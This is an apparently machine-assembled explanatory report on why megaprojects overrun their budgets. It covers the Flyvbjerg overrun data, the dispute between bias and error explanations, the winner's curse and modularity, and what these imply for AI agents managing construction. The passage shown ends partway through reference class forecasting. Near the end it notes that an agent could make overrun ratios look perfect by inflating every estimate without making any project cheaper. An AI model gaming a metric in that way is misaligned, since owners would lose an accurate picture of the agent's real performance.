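# What megaproject failure records predict about autonomous AI project management

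## Large projects, how they are managed, and where AI agents come in

A megaproject is a construction or engineering project that costs roughly a billion dollars or more, usually takes several years and involves many firms. High-speed rail lines, airports, seaports and power stations are typical examples. The billion-dollar threshold is a convention, which *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) uses alongside other characteristics, such as long duration and a mix of public and private parties. Most megaprojects cost more than their owners expected, and researchers have debated the reasons for decades.

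An AI agent is a language model with tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step. Some construction firms and software vendors now want agents to help plan and run building work. Taken far enough, this would produce an AI project manager, meaning one or more agents that set the plan, place orders, direct work and report progress, while people approve only some decisions. No one is known to have built a megaproject this way, so any prediction about an AI-run megaproject is an inference from the records of human-run projects, tests of agents on other work, and a few small physical trials such as those of the company Andon Labs.

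### From business case to commissioning

An imaginary rail line between two cities, with an estimated cost of $5 billion, starts as a business case, a document that explains why the line is worth having, how many people will ride it and what it will cost. To estimate the cost, planners divide the job into smaller and smaller pieces of work (the "work breakdown structure"). *What EVM Is*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes what happens next in US federal programs. Cost analysts use the breakdown to estimate the program's cost over its whole life, analyze the risks, and give the results to the executives who decide whether to go ahead.

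That decision, on the rail line, is the final investment decision, the point at which the owner commits to build. An owner who cancels before it loses mainly the money spent on studies. An owner who cancels afterwards must also break contracts and sell whatever land it has bought. The estimate at the time of the decision is the usual baseline for measuring cost overrun, which is actual cost divided by estimated cost in constant prices. If the line was estimated at $5 billion and finally costs $7.5 billion in the prices used for the estimate, its overrun is 1.5, or 50 percent. The final investment decision is also the clearest case of a human checkpoint, a point at which work may not continue until a named person has reviewed and approved it.

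During design, engineers specify the route, bridges, power supply and signaling in enough detail for someone to build them. They do part of this before the investment decision and often a good deal after it. During procurement, the owner awards contracts for tunnels, track and trains, and orders the equipment that takes longest to make. Construction comes next, followed by commissioning, when engineers switch the systems on, test them together and run empty trains until the safety authority is satisfied. In practice the stages overlap, and a contractor may be digging at one end of the line while designers are still drawing the station at the other.

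An interface is any boundary where two parts, teams or contracts must fit together. On a rail project, for example, the trains have to work with the signals and fit through the tunnel. Many mismatches are not found until commissioning, when most of the money has been spent.

### The schedule network

The schedule for a project like this is a network of activities, each with a duration and links to the activities that must start or finish before it. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide to judging schedules, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the network. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. An activity's total float is the time it can slip before it delays that date.

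GAO explains earned value with the example of a contract to lay 4 miles of track in 4 weeks for $4 million. Suppose the project also needs signaling equipment, which takes a factory 3 weeks to make, and a final week of testing that can begin only when both the track and the equipment are ready. Track plus testing takes 5 weeks, and equipment plus testing takes 4, so the critical path runs through the track and the factory has 1 week of float.

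Scheduling software finds the critical path by going through the network of activities twice. As GAO's *The Forward and Backward Pass* explains, the first pass gives the earliest dates an activity can start and finish, and the second gives the latest dates that still meet a given completion date. The equipment can be ready at the end of week 3 and must be ready by the end of week 4, so it has 1 week of float. If the factory runs 2 weeks late, it uses up that float and delays the opening by 1 week, and the critical path shifts to run through the factory. On a real project with thousands of activities, the path can shift many times, so a manager watching last month's critical path may be watching the wrong work.

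Contingency is time or money held in reserve in case things go wrong. To set the time reserve, planners run a statistical simulation of the schedule network with uncertain durations and find how much reserve they need for a chosen level of confidence in the finish date. For money, the US Department of Energy (DOE) distinguishes two reserves. "Contingency" covers risks that the government owns, and sits inside the project budget but outside the contract. "Management reserve" covers the contractor's own risks. Whoever holds a reserve also decides when to spend it, so an owner who hands procurement to an agent would have to say which reserve the agent may draw on.

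### Earned value

Suppose the track crew has worked for 3 weeks, spent $2 million and laid 1 mile. The plan was to have spent $3 million by now, so a manager who looks only at spending would think the job is under budget. Earned value management corrects this error by valuing the completed work at its planned cost.

| Quantity | Meaning | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budgeted cost of the work due by now | $3 million |
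| Earned value | Budgeted cost of the work done by now | $1 million |
| Actual cost | Money spent on the work done | $2 million |
| Cost performance index | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 0.5 |
| Schedule performance index | Earned value ÷ planned value | 0.33 |

A ratio below 1 means the project is over budget or behind schedule. Each dollar has bought 50 cents' worth of planned work, and the crew has done a third of the work it should have done by now. GAO calculates that the track will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks if nothing changes.

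The same figures also show whether a promise to finish on budget is realistic. The crew has $3 million worth of work left and $2 million of the original budget to do it with. To do that, it would have to produce $1.50 of work for every dollar it spends from here on, three times its rate so far. GAO's *Analyze Performance* gives a rule of thumb that a forecast of final cost is too optimistic when the required efficiency is more than 5 percentage points above the cost index to date. The required efficiency here is 100 points above the index.

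The schedule index has two well-known weaknesses. It weights work by its price, so a cheap part that is holding up the critical path hardly changes it. It also returns to 1 once all 4 miles are down, because earned value then equals planned value, even though the track took three times as long as promised. The cost index doesn't reset this way, so a cost overrun still shows when the work is finished.

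Both ratios also depend on someone correctly recording how much work is finished. GAO reviewed 17 months of contractors' data on the James Webb Space Telescope and found entries for negative amounts of work, tasks performed but never scheduled, and money spent with no work recorded. The contractors could explain the anomalies when asked, but had not always written the explanations down. An agent that manages by these numbers would accept such errors unless someone had built it to look for them.

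### What AI does on construction projects in late 2026

Cameras and drones have the longest record. Samsami (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, reviewed the literature and rated each use of AI by the weight of evidence behind it. Two uses relevant to project control were rated "mature", meaning they had several peer-reviewed studies or commercial deployments: software that tracks progress by comparing site images with the schedule, and drones that survey and inspect from the air. Language models that help with scheduling, document routing or contract review were rated only "emerging", meaning they had early studies or pilots, as were robots that lay bricks, weld or move earth under human oversight. The ratings reflect published evidence, which lags behind the newest models. The review cites a 2020 source for its statement that robots cannot yet build without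 oversight, so the statement is better read as a description of practice than as a limit on what machines can do.

Document handling can be difficult on a large project because the specification has many sections and addenda keep replacing parts of it. Samsami (2026), in *From Chatbots to Coordinated Agents*, built a search tool that feeds documents to a language model and tested it on an invented bridge repair job with 16 specification sections, 6 addenda and 24 questions. With only the original specification in its index, the tool answered none of the questions affected by addenda correctly. Adding the addenda raised this to 50 percent. Adding information about which text replaced which raised it to 100 percent, but the score on distractor questions then fell from 87.5 to 62.5 percent. With so few questions, one or two answers account for much of that fall. The first result still suggests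 that a site may get wrong answers if it loads its contract documents once and never updates them.

Estimates of how many construction firms use these AI tools depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Dampened Expectations* (2026) is the source of the most quoted figure. It reports a survey of 951 respondents that the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, ran with the software company Sage in November and December 2025. Sixty-one percent said their firms either already used AI or planned to invest more in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. That figure includes firms that only have plans. The breakdown by task is more informative, with 45 percent of firms using AI for office and administrative work, 23 percent for estimating and 20 percent for design or preconstruction. Most of the firms surveyed do not build megaprojects. Only 7 percent of those that gave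 their revenue had done more than $500 million of work in the year.

Other surveys found lower AI use. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported on a global poll of 1,000 design and construction professionals by the software firm Bluebeam, in which 27 percent used AI in their operations and just over half still used paper during design. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, cites a Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors survey of more than 2,200 professionals, in which 45 percent reported no AI use and fewer than 1 percent had AI fully embedded across the organization. Little had changed by October 2026, when Building Design + Construction's *AI paradox* (2026) reported, from a newer Bluebeam survey of 750 US professionals, that most firms had not moved beyond pilots.

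Contractors expect much more of AI than this. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) gathered 1,830 responses in July and August. In it, 67 percent of contractors expected AI to have its greatest impact in their firm on estimating and bidding, 62 percent on scheduling and planning, and 49 percent on project management. Most of the people making these forecasts have not yet tried it.

Vendors and their customers go further. *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement* (Quirke, 2026) describes a report by the contractor Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which projects that AI can cut total project costs by 17 to 20 percent and timelines by 22 to 25 percent. Suffolk has a stake in the idea. It is also helping to develop a scheduling agent sold by ALICE Technologies, according to *Agents of Change* (Thompson, 2026), an article on the vendor's own site.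 ALICE Technologies (2026) promotes the coming of the "autonomous construction company". A buyer would want to see the cost and duration of a finished project compared with those of a similar project built without the software, but none of these documents includes that comparison.

### A scale of autonomy

These products are better sorted by what they may change without human approval than by whether vendors call them "agentic". Vendors use that word for both simple workflow automation and systems that re-plan a job on their own. Samsami points out that an agent with permission to write records into a project's document system or asset register is no longer advisory. Three levels are enough to classify the products this way.

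| Level | What the software does | What people do | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Produces a forecast, draft or alert | Make every decision and carry it out | Progress tracking from images, cost estimates, draft schedules |
| Acting with approval | Prepares an action and carries it out after sign-off | Approve each significant step | Pilots in document routing; some supervised machines |
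| Acting with few checkpoints | Plans, orders, directs work and reports | Approve a handful of decisions | No documented megaproject |

In nearly all documented uses, AI only gives advice. Supervised machines are harder to place on the scale. An excavator digging inside a marked area controls where its bucket goes next, but a person chose the area and is standing by to stop it. The second level seems the best fit because the machine has considerable freedom, but only over a very small matter.

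A firm can move from the first level to the second without buying anything. Someone finds it tedious to copy the scheduling assistant's suggestions by hand and gives it permission to update the live schedule. Its errors then reach every subcontractor who works from that schedule. Company rules about this would help, but Loria (2026) reported in October, in *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, that a Berkeley Research Group survey found construction behind other industries on policies for human oversight of AI.

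AI agents that manage an entire construction project so far exist only in fiction. *The Building Company*, a short story Dean W. Ball published on Hyperdimensional in September 2025, follows a cloud-based agent that builds a 75,000-square-foot warehouse. After a drone and a rover survey the field, the agent simulates every step of construction 10,000 times, draws up the schedule and bill of materials, and files the paperwork with a city planning department that has its own agent. Robots then build the warehouse, working day and night where the law allows, while the agent monitors each robot and adjusts the plan. People remain on call to repair broken robots, and some jurisdictions still require a human safety inspector on site. Cameras record every pipe and concrete pour, and the city can view the data in real time.

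The story describes full autonomy in detail, and it is useful partly because of what it leaves out. The company makes the same few products repeatedly and owns the whole process, so it has no disputes with contractors. Its buildings have one floor because the robots mostly cannot climb stairs. A rail line is nearly the opposite. It is a one-off design that passes through other people's land and is built over many years by firms with separate contracts and lawyers. The story also assumes that the simulations found the pitfalls, but whether they would do so on a megaproject is much of what is in dispute.

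### Planner, incentives or work

To help predict whether an AI project manager would repeat a given failure, this report sorts causes by whether they lie in the human planner, the incentives, or the work itself. This sorting and the earlier scale are the report's own, and the project literature does not divide causes in quite this way.

The 4 miles of track that were planned for 4 weeks but heading for 12 could have been late for different reasons. The planner may have sincerely believed in 4 weeks and never checked how long similar jobs had taken. In that case the cause lies in the planner, and a different planner might avoid it. Tests can examine whether an AI agent would. Or the planner may have known that 4 weeks was unrealistic but written it down anyway, because a 12-week bid would have lost the contract. The cause then lies in the incentives, and replacing the planner with an AI agent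 doesn't by itself change them, since the firm that instructs the agent still wants to win the work. Or the crew may have struck rock that no survey had found. That cause lies in the work itself, and any planner would have met the same rock, though one that could survey more cheaply might have found it sooner.

The performance indexes are identical in all three cases. They measure how far the job has slipped but not why, which is one reason the dispute over causes has lasted so long.

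Contractors tend to attribute delays to problems in carrying out the work. In AGC's summer survey, 42 percent said that shortages of workers, their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects. Twenty-nine percent named shortages or long lead times for electrical equipment, 28 percent an owner's order to halt or redesign, and 26 percent government delays such as missing approvals or inspectors. An AI project manager might order transformers earlier, but it could not supply more electricians and would still have to wait for inspectors. These answers warrant some caution, because few contractors will tell their trade association that the plan was bad from the start, and most of the firms are small. Some answers also fit more than one category of cause. An owner might order a redesign because the business case was rushed, because a politician wanted an extra station, or because digging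 revealed something the engineers could not have learned otherwise.

Most real failures are mixed in this way, which affects the prediction. If an agent estimates honestly but works for an owner who needs a low number, its better estimate may never reach the people who make the final investment decision.

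## How far large projects overrun, and the dispute over why

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares estimated with actual cost on 11,011 projects, including 372 rail projects. Of the rail projects, 27 percent overran by more than 50 percent. For the imaginary $5 billion rail line, an overrun of that size would mean a final cost above $7.5 billion.

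The researchers sorted the projects into 23 types and measured every overrun from the final investment decision, in constant prices. The projects come from 126 countries and have a combined value of almost $5 trillion. Bent Flyvbjerg and co-authors have been adding to this database for more than 20 years, and many of the best-known figures about megaprojects come from some version of it.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun (actual ÷ estimate) | Share above 1.5 |
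|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

In the table, IT has a much higher mean than rail, even though a smaller share of IT projects went past 1.5, because some IT projects overran by enormous amounts.

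The database includes only projects with reliable written records, such as owners' accounts and audit reports. Organizations that keep good records and are willing to share them are probably better run than most, so the researchers expect the true figures to be somewhat worse. Some of the worst averages are also based on very few projects. One extreme overrun among the 25 nuclear storage projects, for example, could change their mean substantially. Most of the 11,011 projects cost far less than a billion dollars, so the table is useful for judging megaprojects mainly in categories where large projects are normal, such as nuclear power.

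### Half of projects, or nine in ten?

Of the 11,011 projects, 5,596 (51 percent) cost more than their estimate. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* explains that the widely quoted figure of 91.5 percent covers projects that went over budget, over schedule, or both, so it includes projects that finished late but under budget.

The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) summarizes an interview with Alexander Budzier, one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors, about a larger version of the data. In this larger dataset, 50 percent of projects came in on budget or better, but only 8 percent were both on budget and on time, so about 42 percent kept to their budget but finished late. Only 0.5 percent were on budget, on time, and delivered the benefits that their owners had promised.

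Half is still a misleading figure for someone planning a railway, because nearly half the projects in the dataset are IT projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of IT alone, found overruns and underruns about equally common. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86 percent of transport infrastructure projects ran over budget, with a mean overrun of 28 percent. The 86 percent comes from a 2002 sample of 258 projects, and the share in the newer dataset is probably lower, because if half its IT projects ran over, then only about half of all the others did too.

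These numbers don't measure whether a project was worth building. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that "cost" in the database means construction cost, without financing, operation or maintenance. For transport projects, "benefits" means traffic in the first year. Välilä accepts the database as a source on forecasting errors but objects when researchers conclude from it that the projects waste society's resources. In Välilä's simulations, forecast errors as large as the recorded ones did not always mean a loss. The Sydney Opera House, which overran by 1,400 percent, is the usual example of a terrible project that produced a very valuable building.

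Välilä also notes that the database is not freely accessible. Outsiders therefore cannot check the entries or try a different way of sorting them. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that open data would be ideal, but said owners often insist on non-disclosure agreements. The explanation is reasonable, but the field still relies heavily on one group's records. Budzier runs a firm that advises governments on major projects, so the group has some commercial interest in the subject.

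### The fat tail

An owner who builds one megaproject cares less about the average than about the chance of a catastrophe. Overruns have a fat tail if extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, the kind of curve that economists use for very large incomes:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α, for x ≥ x_min

Here X is a project's overrun ratio and x_min is the threshold at which the tail begins. The formula gives the chance that a project past the threshold will also go past x. The exponent α sets how quickly that chance falls as x rises. If α is 2, a quarter of the projects that reach a given overrun ratio go on to reach double it, and if α is 1, half do.

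Alpha also determines whether the average overrun is finite. When alpha is 1, overruns twice as large are half as common, so each doubling in size adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. The mean is also infinite when alpha is below 1. When alpha is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite but the variance, the standard measure of spread, is infinite. The average of past projects then approaches the true mean, but often too slowly to be useful. When alpha is above 2, the mean and variance are both finite.

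An infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, and every actual project's cost is still finite. In practice, one more extreme project could shift the average so far that the figure the owner had been using would be useless.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted one alpha to four types of project they call "modular natives" (solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines) and another to the remaining 19 types combined. The modular group had an alpha of 2.63, which means that of every 100 projects that reach a given point in the tail, 16 would go on to reach twice that point. The other group had an alpha of 0.97, so 51 in every 100 would. The researchers conclude from this that the 19 types carry infinite and unpredictable risk.

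That conclusion may not apply to a railway or a power station, because IT supplies 5,360 of the second group's 10,399 projects, or 52 percent. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg and others, compared all 23 project types separately and found that only IT had an alpha at or below 1. Every physical type, even nuclear storage, therefore had a finite mean. The fattest tail dominates the far end of pooled data, so the 0.97 may largely describe software.

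If IT is removed from the second group in the published table, the mean overrun falls from 1.54 to 1.33, while the share of projects above 1.5 stays at about 19 percent. The 18 remaining types, all physical projects, therefore go badly wrong about as often as IT projects do, but on average they overrun by less.

Many of the IT projects are also tiny. In the 2022 study, the median estimate was $0.7 million, and the largest overrun was on a workflow customization that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The fitted curve gives that job the same weight as a project a thousand times its size.

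### Where the tail starts

Turning alpha into a probability also requires the threshold where the tail starts, x_min, which the 2026 paper doesn't give for either group. The second group's alpha of 0.97 cannot describe the whole range of overruns. If the tail started at 1, where overruns begin, 67 percent of the group's over-budget projects would have passed 1.5, but the actual share was between 35 and 39 percent, depending on how many of the modular projects ran over. Without the threshold, no one can use the 0.97 to work out the chance that a $5 billion railway will cost $20 billion.

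The IT study is more helpful because Flyvbjerg and colleagues published their thresholds. (Their exponent is one higher than the alpha used here, so their 2.3 is an alpha of 1.3.) They first set the threshold at 1, which gave an alpha of 2.2. A standard procedure for finding the best-fitting threshold then moved it to 2, which gave 1.3. At thresholds between about 7 and 19, alpha fell below 1. The distribution fitted to the same projects can therefore have a finite mean and variance, a finite mean only, or neither, depending on where the analyst starts the tail.

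Even so, the data support a fat tail. The researchers also tried a lognormal distribution, which is skewed but always has a finite mean, and it fitted the data worse. With the threshold at 2, the fitted curve puts 41 percent of the projects that at least doubled in cost above four times their estimate, and 12 percent above ten times. Overruns beyond ten times were more common in the data than the curve predicts.

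For physical megaprojects, the safest evidence is the share that overran by more than 50 percent, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. More than half of nuclear power plants overran by that much. An owner who added the mean rail overrun of 39 percent to the budget as contingency would still have run out of money on at least 27 percent of the rail projects in the data. A few successful trials of an AI project manager would also be weak evidence about the risk of very large overruns, since most projects avoid them anyway.

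### Bias or error

Researchers broadly agree that large projects tend to overrun, but their disagreement over the reasons has been unusually bitter. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reported on the best-known attack, in which the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui described two schools. "Evolutionists" attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and definition between conception and completion. "Psycho-strategists" blame deception, unjustified optimism and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own plans. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui put Flyvbjerg in the second school and called his findings "fake news". Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied at length, and counted 15 uses of the word "myth" in their paper.

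In that reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes, bad ground and bad weather cause overruns, but deny that these are root causes. They argue that planners know from many past projects that such things happen, and still budget too little for them. In their view the root cause is the planner's bias. A biased planner underestimates how much the scope will change, and the project goes over budget when it does.

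The main statistical argument Flyvbjerg and his colleagues make is that honest mistakes should produce estimates that are too high about as often as too low. In the 258 transport projects, estimates were too low far more often, and if both errors were equally likely, the chance of so lopsided a result would be below one in a thousand. They also cite interviews in which planners admitted lowering cost figures to get projects funded, which is strategic misrepresentation rather than honest optimism. Flyvbjerg uses "bias" for both. Predicting what an AI agent would do requires separating the two, because honest optimism comes from the planner's own judgment, while deliberate understatement comes from the incentives the planner faces.

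More recent evidence for the bias school concerns managers who believe that their project is unlike any other. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier et al., 2024) tested whether this belief is associated with poor forecasts and poor results. According to the Project Management Institute's summary of Budzier's research, the biggest single warning sign of a cost blowout is that people on a project start to call it unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025), Flyvbjerg admits that he made the same mistake when he assumed that nuclear decommissioning was too new to learn anything from other projects. A Swedish official suggested using Flyvbjerg's own transport data as a minimum and adjusting the figure later.

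A link between claims of uniqueness and overruns is weaker evidence than it seems, though the anecdote is persuasive. Managers who call their project unusual may be right, and unusual projects may overrun because they are hard. To separate the effect of the manager's belief from the effect of the project's difficulty, a researcher has to judge how unusual each project was without relying on the manager's opinion.

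### The critics' case

The critics' best argument is that an estimate and a final cost often cover different scopes. Suppose the rail line's $5 billion estimate covered four stations, and a city council then secured a fifth. The final cost would include a station that the estimate didn't. It seems harsh to call the estimator biased for this, and some of the "overrun" paid for a station that people wanted.

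The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Reducing the gap between cost estimates and outturns for major infrastructure projects* lists scope changes and incomplete designs after work has begun among the common problems, and recommends that owners finish the scope, design and exploration before work starts. In *Toward a systemic view to cost overrun causation in infrastructure projects*, Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love and colleagues criticize much of the research as superficial and repetitive, and argue that it should move away from looking for a single cause. *Bias versus error* (Ika, Pinto and colleagues, 2022), which Love also co-authored, treats error and bias as two possible explanations for why projects fall short.

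Flyvbjerg's side answers that no estimator could have known this city would want a fifth station, but rail projects in general acquire extra scope, and an estimator with records of finished projects could have allowed for the usual amount. This is the idea behind reference class forecasting. It works for the average project but less well for an extreme one, where an estimator would have had to set aside several times the expected cost for something that probably wouldn't happen.

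The two sides also disagree about how to measure overruns, and Flyvbjerg's side has mostly had the stronger argument. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overrun, and would measure from the award of contracts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the baseline should depend on the question. The contract price is the right baseline for judging a contractor, but it can't be used to judge whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost, because they approved it before the contract existed. They also cite a study by Love of 58 Australian transport projects, which used the contract baseline and still found that 55 overran.

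Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the original 258 projects were not a representative sample. Flyvbjerg's group had acknowledged this in 2002, but argued that the missing projects were probably worse. As counter-evidence, the critics cite a database of 542 projects from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34 percent ran over budget. But the institute had removed the 56 largest overruns, which would lower that share, and it assumed that no early overrun had occurred where it lacked data on a project's early costs. In the 51 projects for which its researchers collected figures by hand, 65 percent ran over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52 percent.

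The critics also named five studies of state highways in the US, some with larger samples. The average project in those studies cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in Flyvbjerg's sample.

### Overruns without a biased planner

Flyvbjerg's argument from the direction of the errors has a serious flaw. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) explains that choosing between projects can produce overruns even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, has little to do with scope or complexity.

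Suppose four possible rail lines would each cost $5 billion to build, and estimators put them at $4 billion, $4.5 billion, $5.5 billion and $6 billion. The estimates are right on average. The owner can only justify a line that costs less than $5 billion, so it builds the first two, and they overrun by 25 and 11 percent. The two overestimates never appear in a database of finished projects, because no one built those lines. A researcher who studied the finished lines would find that every estimate had been too low, and might well conclude that the estimators were optimists.

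Eliasson doesn't deny that psychological and political biases exist, but argues that a lopsided set of errors cannot prove them or show how much of the overrun they explain. The objection doesn't apply to the planners' admissions, which don't rely on the statistics, but interviews cannot show how common the practice is either.

Eliasson also followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans from 2010 to 2022. Cost estimates rose by an average of 28 percent for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next. Costs rose by only 7 percent from the go-ahead for construction to completion. The true increases were larger, because Eliasson adjusted for construction prices, which had risen faster than general inflation. Most projects' costs changed little, but a minority with very large increases pulled up the average.

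Swedish projects look well controlled when their costs are measured from the go-ahead. The problem arises earlier, when a project first enters the national plan. The government can drop a project at several later points, but it very rarely does, even when the cost has risen sharply. Eliasson sees this early, effectively irrevocable commitment as the root problem, because it turns ordinary uncertainty into overruns and gives everyone who will benefit from the project a reason to keep the first estimate low. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration as well as for a university, so some sympathy for the agency's estimators is to be expected. The argument still fits the figures. With it, Eliasson attempts to reconcile the two schools by arguing that complexity makes early estimates unreliable and that several kinds of bias then stop anyone from reconsidering.

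Sweden's pattern isn't universal. Eliasson cites an Italian study in which the large overruns came during construction, possibly because the authorities had added generous contingencies and contractors took advantage of them.

Flyvbjerg's own group proposed another explanation that doesn't require a biased planner. They suggested that extreme overruns in IT occur because the parts of a system depend on each other, so a fault in one can set off a chain of faults in others. Most faults stop quickly, but a few spread through the whole system. In the group's computer simulation of this process, a problem in a single component could produce substantial overruns. An optimistic planner would presumably still underestimate how far such a chain can run.

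The two schools may therefore be explaining different features of the same data. Bias and selection explain well why the average overrun is above 1, but they explain less well why one project overruns by 10 percent and another, planned by similar people under similar pressure, by 400 percent. Interdependence between a project's parts may better explain that difference.

### Modular and bespoke projects

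If chains of faults produce the tail, a project made of parts that hardly affect each other should have a thinner tail. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou set out to test this theory in 2026. They borrow a definition of a module as a unit whose elements connect strongly with each other and only weakly with anything outside, so a fault in one module tends to stay there. Workers build a solar farm, for example, by combining identical cells into panels, panels into arrays, and arrays into a farm, following the same rules at every level, and they replace any panel that fails.

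A bespoke project such as a hydroelectric dam, by contrast, has to fit one particular valley, and its design depends on rock that engineers can only partly see before they dig. If the rock turns out to be weak, the foundations change, and the dam above them may have to change too.

The modular projects overran by 12 percent on average and the others by 54 percent. Eight percent of the modular projects went past 1.5, compared with 19 percent of the others. Repetition may add to the modular projects' advantage, because builders learn from it. The researchers report that the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of production, whereas nuclear power, which is highly customized, has generally become more expensive as the industry built more of it.

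The test is less convincing than the theory. No one has an accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so the researchers first ranked the 23 types by mean overrun, noticed that the best performers looked modular, and then labeled the top four "modular natives". A group chosen this way was bound to have lower overruns than the rest. The researchers give engineering reasons for each choice, but the dividing line falls between pipelines, at 1.14, and roads, at 1.15. The modular group is also mostly pipelines, which make up 437 of its 612 projects and 42 of the 51 that went past 1.5.

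Falling panel prices may also explain solar power's results. Prices fell by about 90 percent in a decade, so an owner who estimated a solar farm's cost at one year's prices and bought the panels a year or two later might come in under budget regardless of the design. The researchers ask others to repeat the test with better data, which seems wise given that the sample includes only 41 solar projects.

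Even so, some version of the theory is probably right. Solar farms and nuclear plants both have planners who want approval, owners who want a low estimate, and suppliers who want the contract, yet the mean overrun was 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear plants. Bias alone could explain that gap only if it were far stronger among nuclear planners, so a large part of the difference must come from the work itself.

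### Would replacing the planner help?

The records of human-run projects are the only evidence here, and each explanation of them leads to a different prediction about an AI planner.

If honest optimism causes much of the overrun, replacing the human planner with an AI agent could help a lot. The agent could read the records of every finished rail project before making an estimate, and it would have no career at stake. Researchers can test whether agents are less optimistic than people. If the cause is deliberate understatement, the case for replacement is much weaker, because the owner's incentives stay the same.

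The winner's curse would affect an agent as much as a person, though better information would reduce it. In the example of the four rail lines, an agent that halved the size of every error would produce estimates of $4.5 billion, $4.75 billion, $5.25 billion and $5.5 billion, and the average overrun on the two lines built would fall from 18 to 8 percent. But cheap estimates could make the problem worse. An owner who can afford to study forty routes instead of four, and builds whichever looks cheapest, is more likely to choose one whose estimate is far too low. If the agent reported how many options it had rejected, and not just the best one, the owner would have a reason to be suspicious of the estimate.

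If complexity is the main cause, an AI planner will face the same difficulties that human planners do. It might notice sooner that a change in the foundations affects the signaling, which could keep some faults from causing others. It could also spread its own mistakes faster. We cannot tell from the record of human projects which effect would be larger.

Modularity offers an AI project manager a more promising route, since an agent could choose designs with more repetition. A railway can use identical station buildings and bridge spans even where the terrain varies. But the first projects that owners hand over to agents will probably be repetitive ones, such as solar farms and warehouses, because those are the easiest to automate. Human managers already bring solar farms in close to their estimates, so an agent that did the same would provide very little evidence of how it would manage a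 nuclear plant.

Cost overrun alone would be a poor measure of such an agent. An agent could bring the mean ratio of final to estimated cost for nuclear power down from 2.20 to 1 by multiplying every estimate by 2.2, without making any plant cheaper. The estimates would be more honest, and some owners who saw them would sensibly decide not to build. Testing whether the agent lowers the cost of building would require comparing its final cost per megawatt, or per mile of track, with what people achieve on similar projects.

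## Optimistic estimates of cost, time and success

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has taken longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this error in 1979 and named it the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied it in 1994 in people's forecasts of their own tasks. It is the best-known explanation for honest optimism in project estimates. Changing the planner could remove honest optimism more easily than any other cause of overruns.

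Kahneman and Tversky attributed optimistic estimates to the way people build them. A planner who takes the "inside view" starts from the plan, breaks the job into steps, estimates each one and adds them up. The total leaves out any event that isn't in the plan. A rail estimate made this way includes tunnels and track, but not a landowner's lawsuit or a contractor's bankruptcy. Each such event is unlikely, so leaving it out seems reasonable, but so many are possible that some will probably happen.

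A planner taking the "outside view" sets the plan aside and looks up what happened on similar projects. The final costs of those projects already include the expense of court cases and bankruptcies that the planner might not have thought of.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, set out the theory along with the first practical use, which was to forecast the cost of large transport projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) divides the method into five steps. For a rail line with an estimate of $2.0 billion at the final investment decision, they might go like this:

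1. Choose a class of finished projects, large enough to show a pattern and similar enough to be relevant. The 372 rail projects in Flyvbjerg's database are one candidate.
2. Record how those projects turned out. Their mean overrun was 1.39, and 27 percent of them went past 1.5.
3. Judge where the new project falls among them. The planners might argue that their line has no tunnels and should overrun by only 10 percent.
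4. Ask how well judgments of this kind have predicted results in the past.
5. Move the judgment towards the class average, and move it further if such judgments have been unreliable.

The first two steps already give a forecast. Multiplying $2.0 billion by 1.39 gives an expected cost of $2.78 billion. Based on the records, there is a 27 percent chance that the cost will exceed $3.0 billion, or 1.5 times the original figure.

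The last three steps let the planners use what they know about their own line, but only as far as their record justifies. A simple version of the correction is:

forecast = class mean + r × (planners' judgment − class mean)

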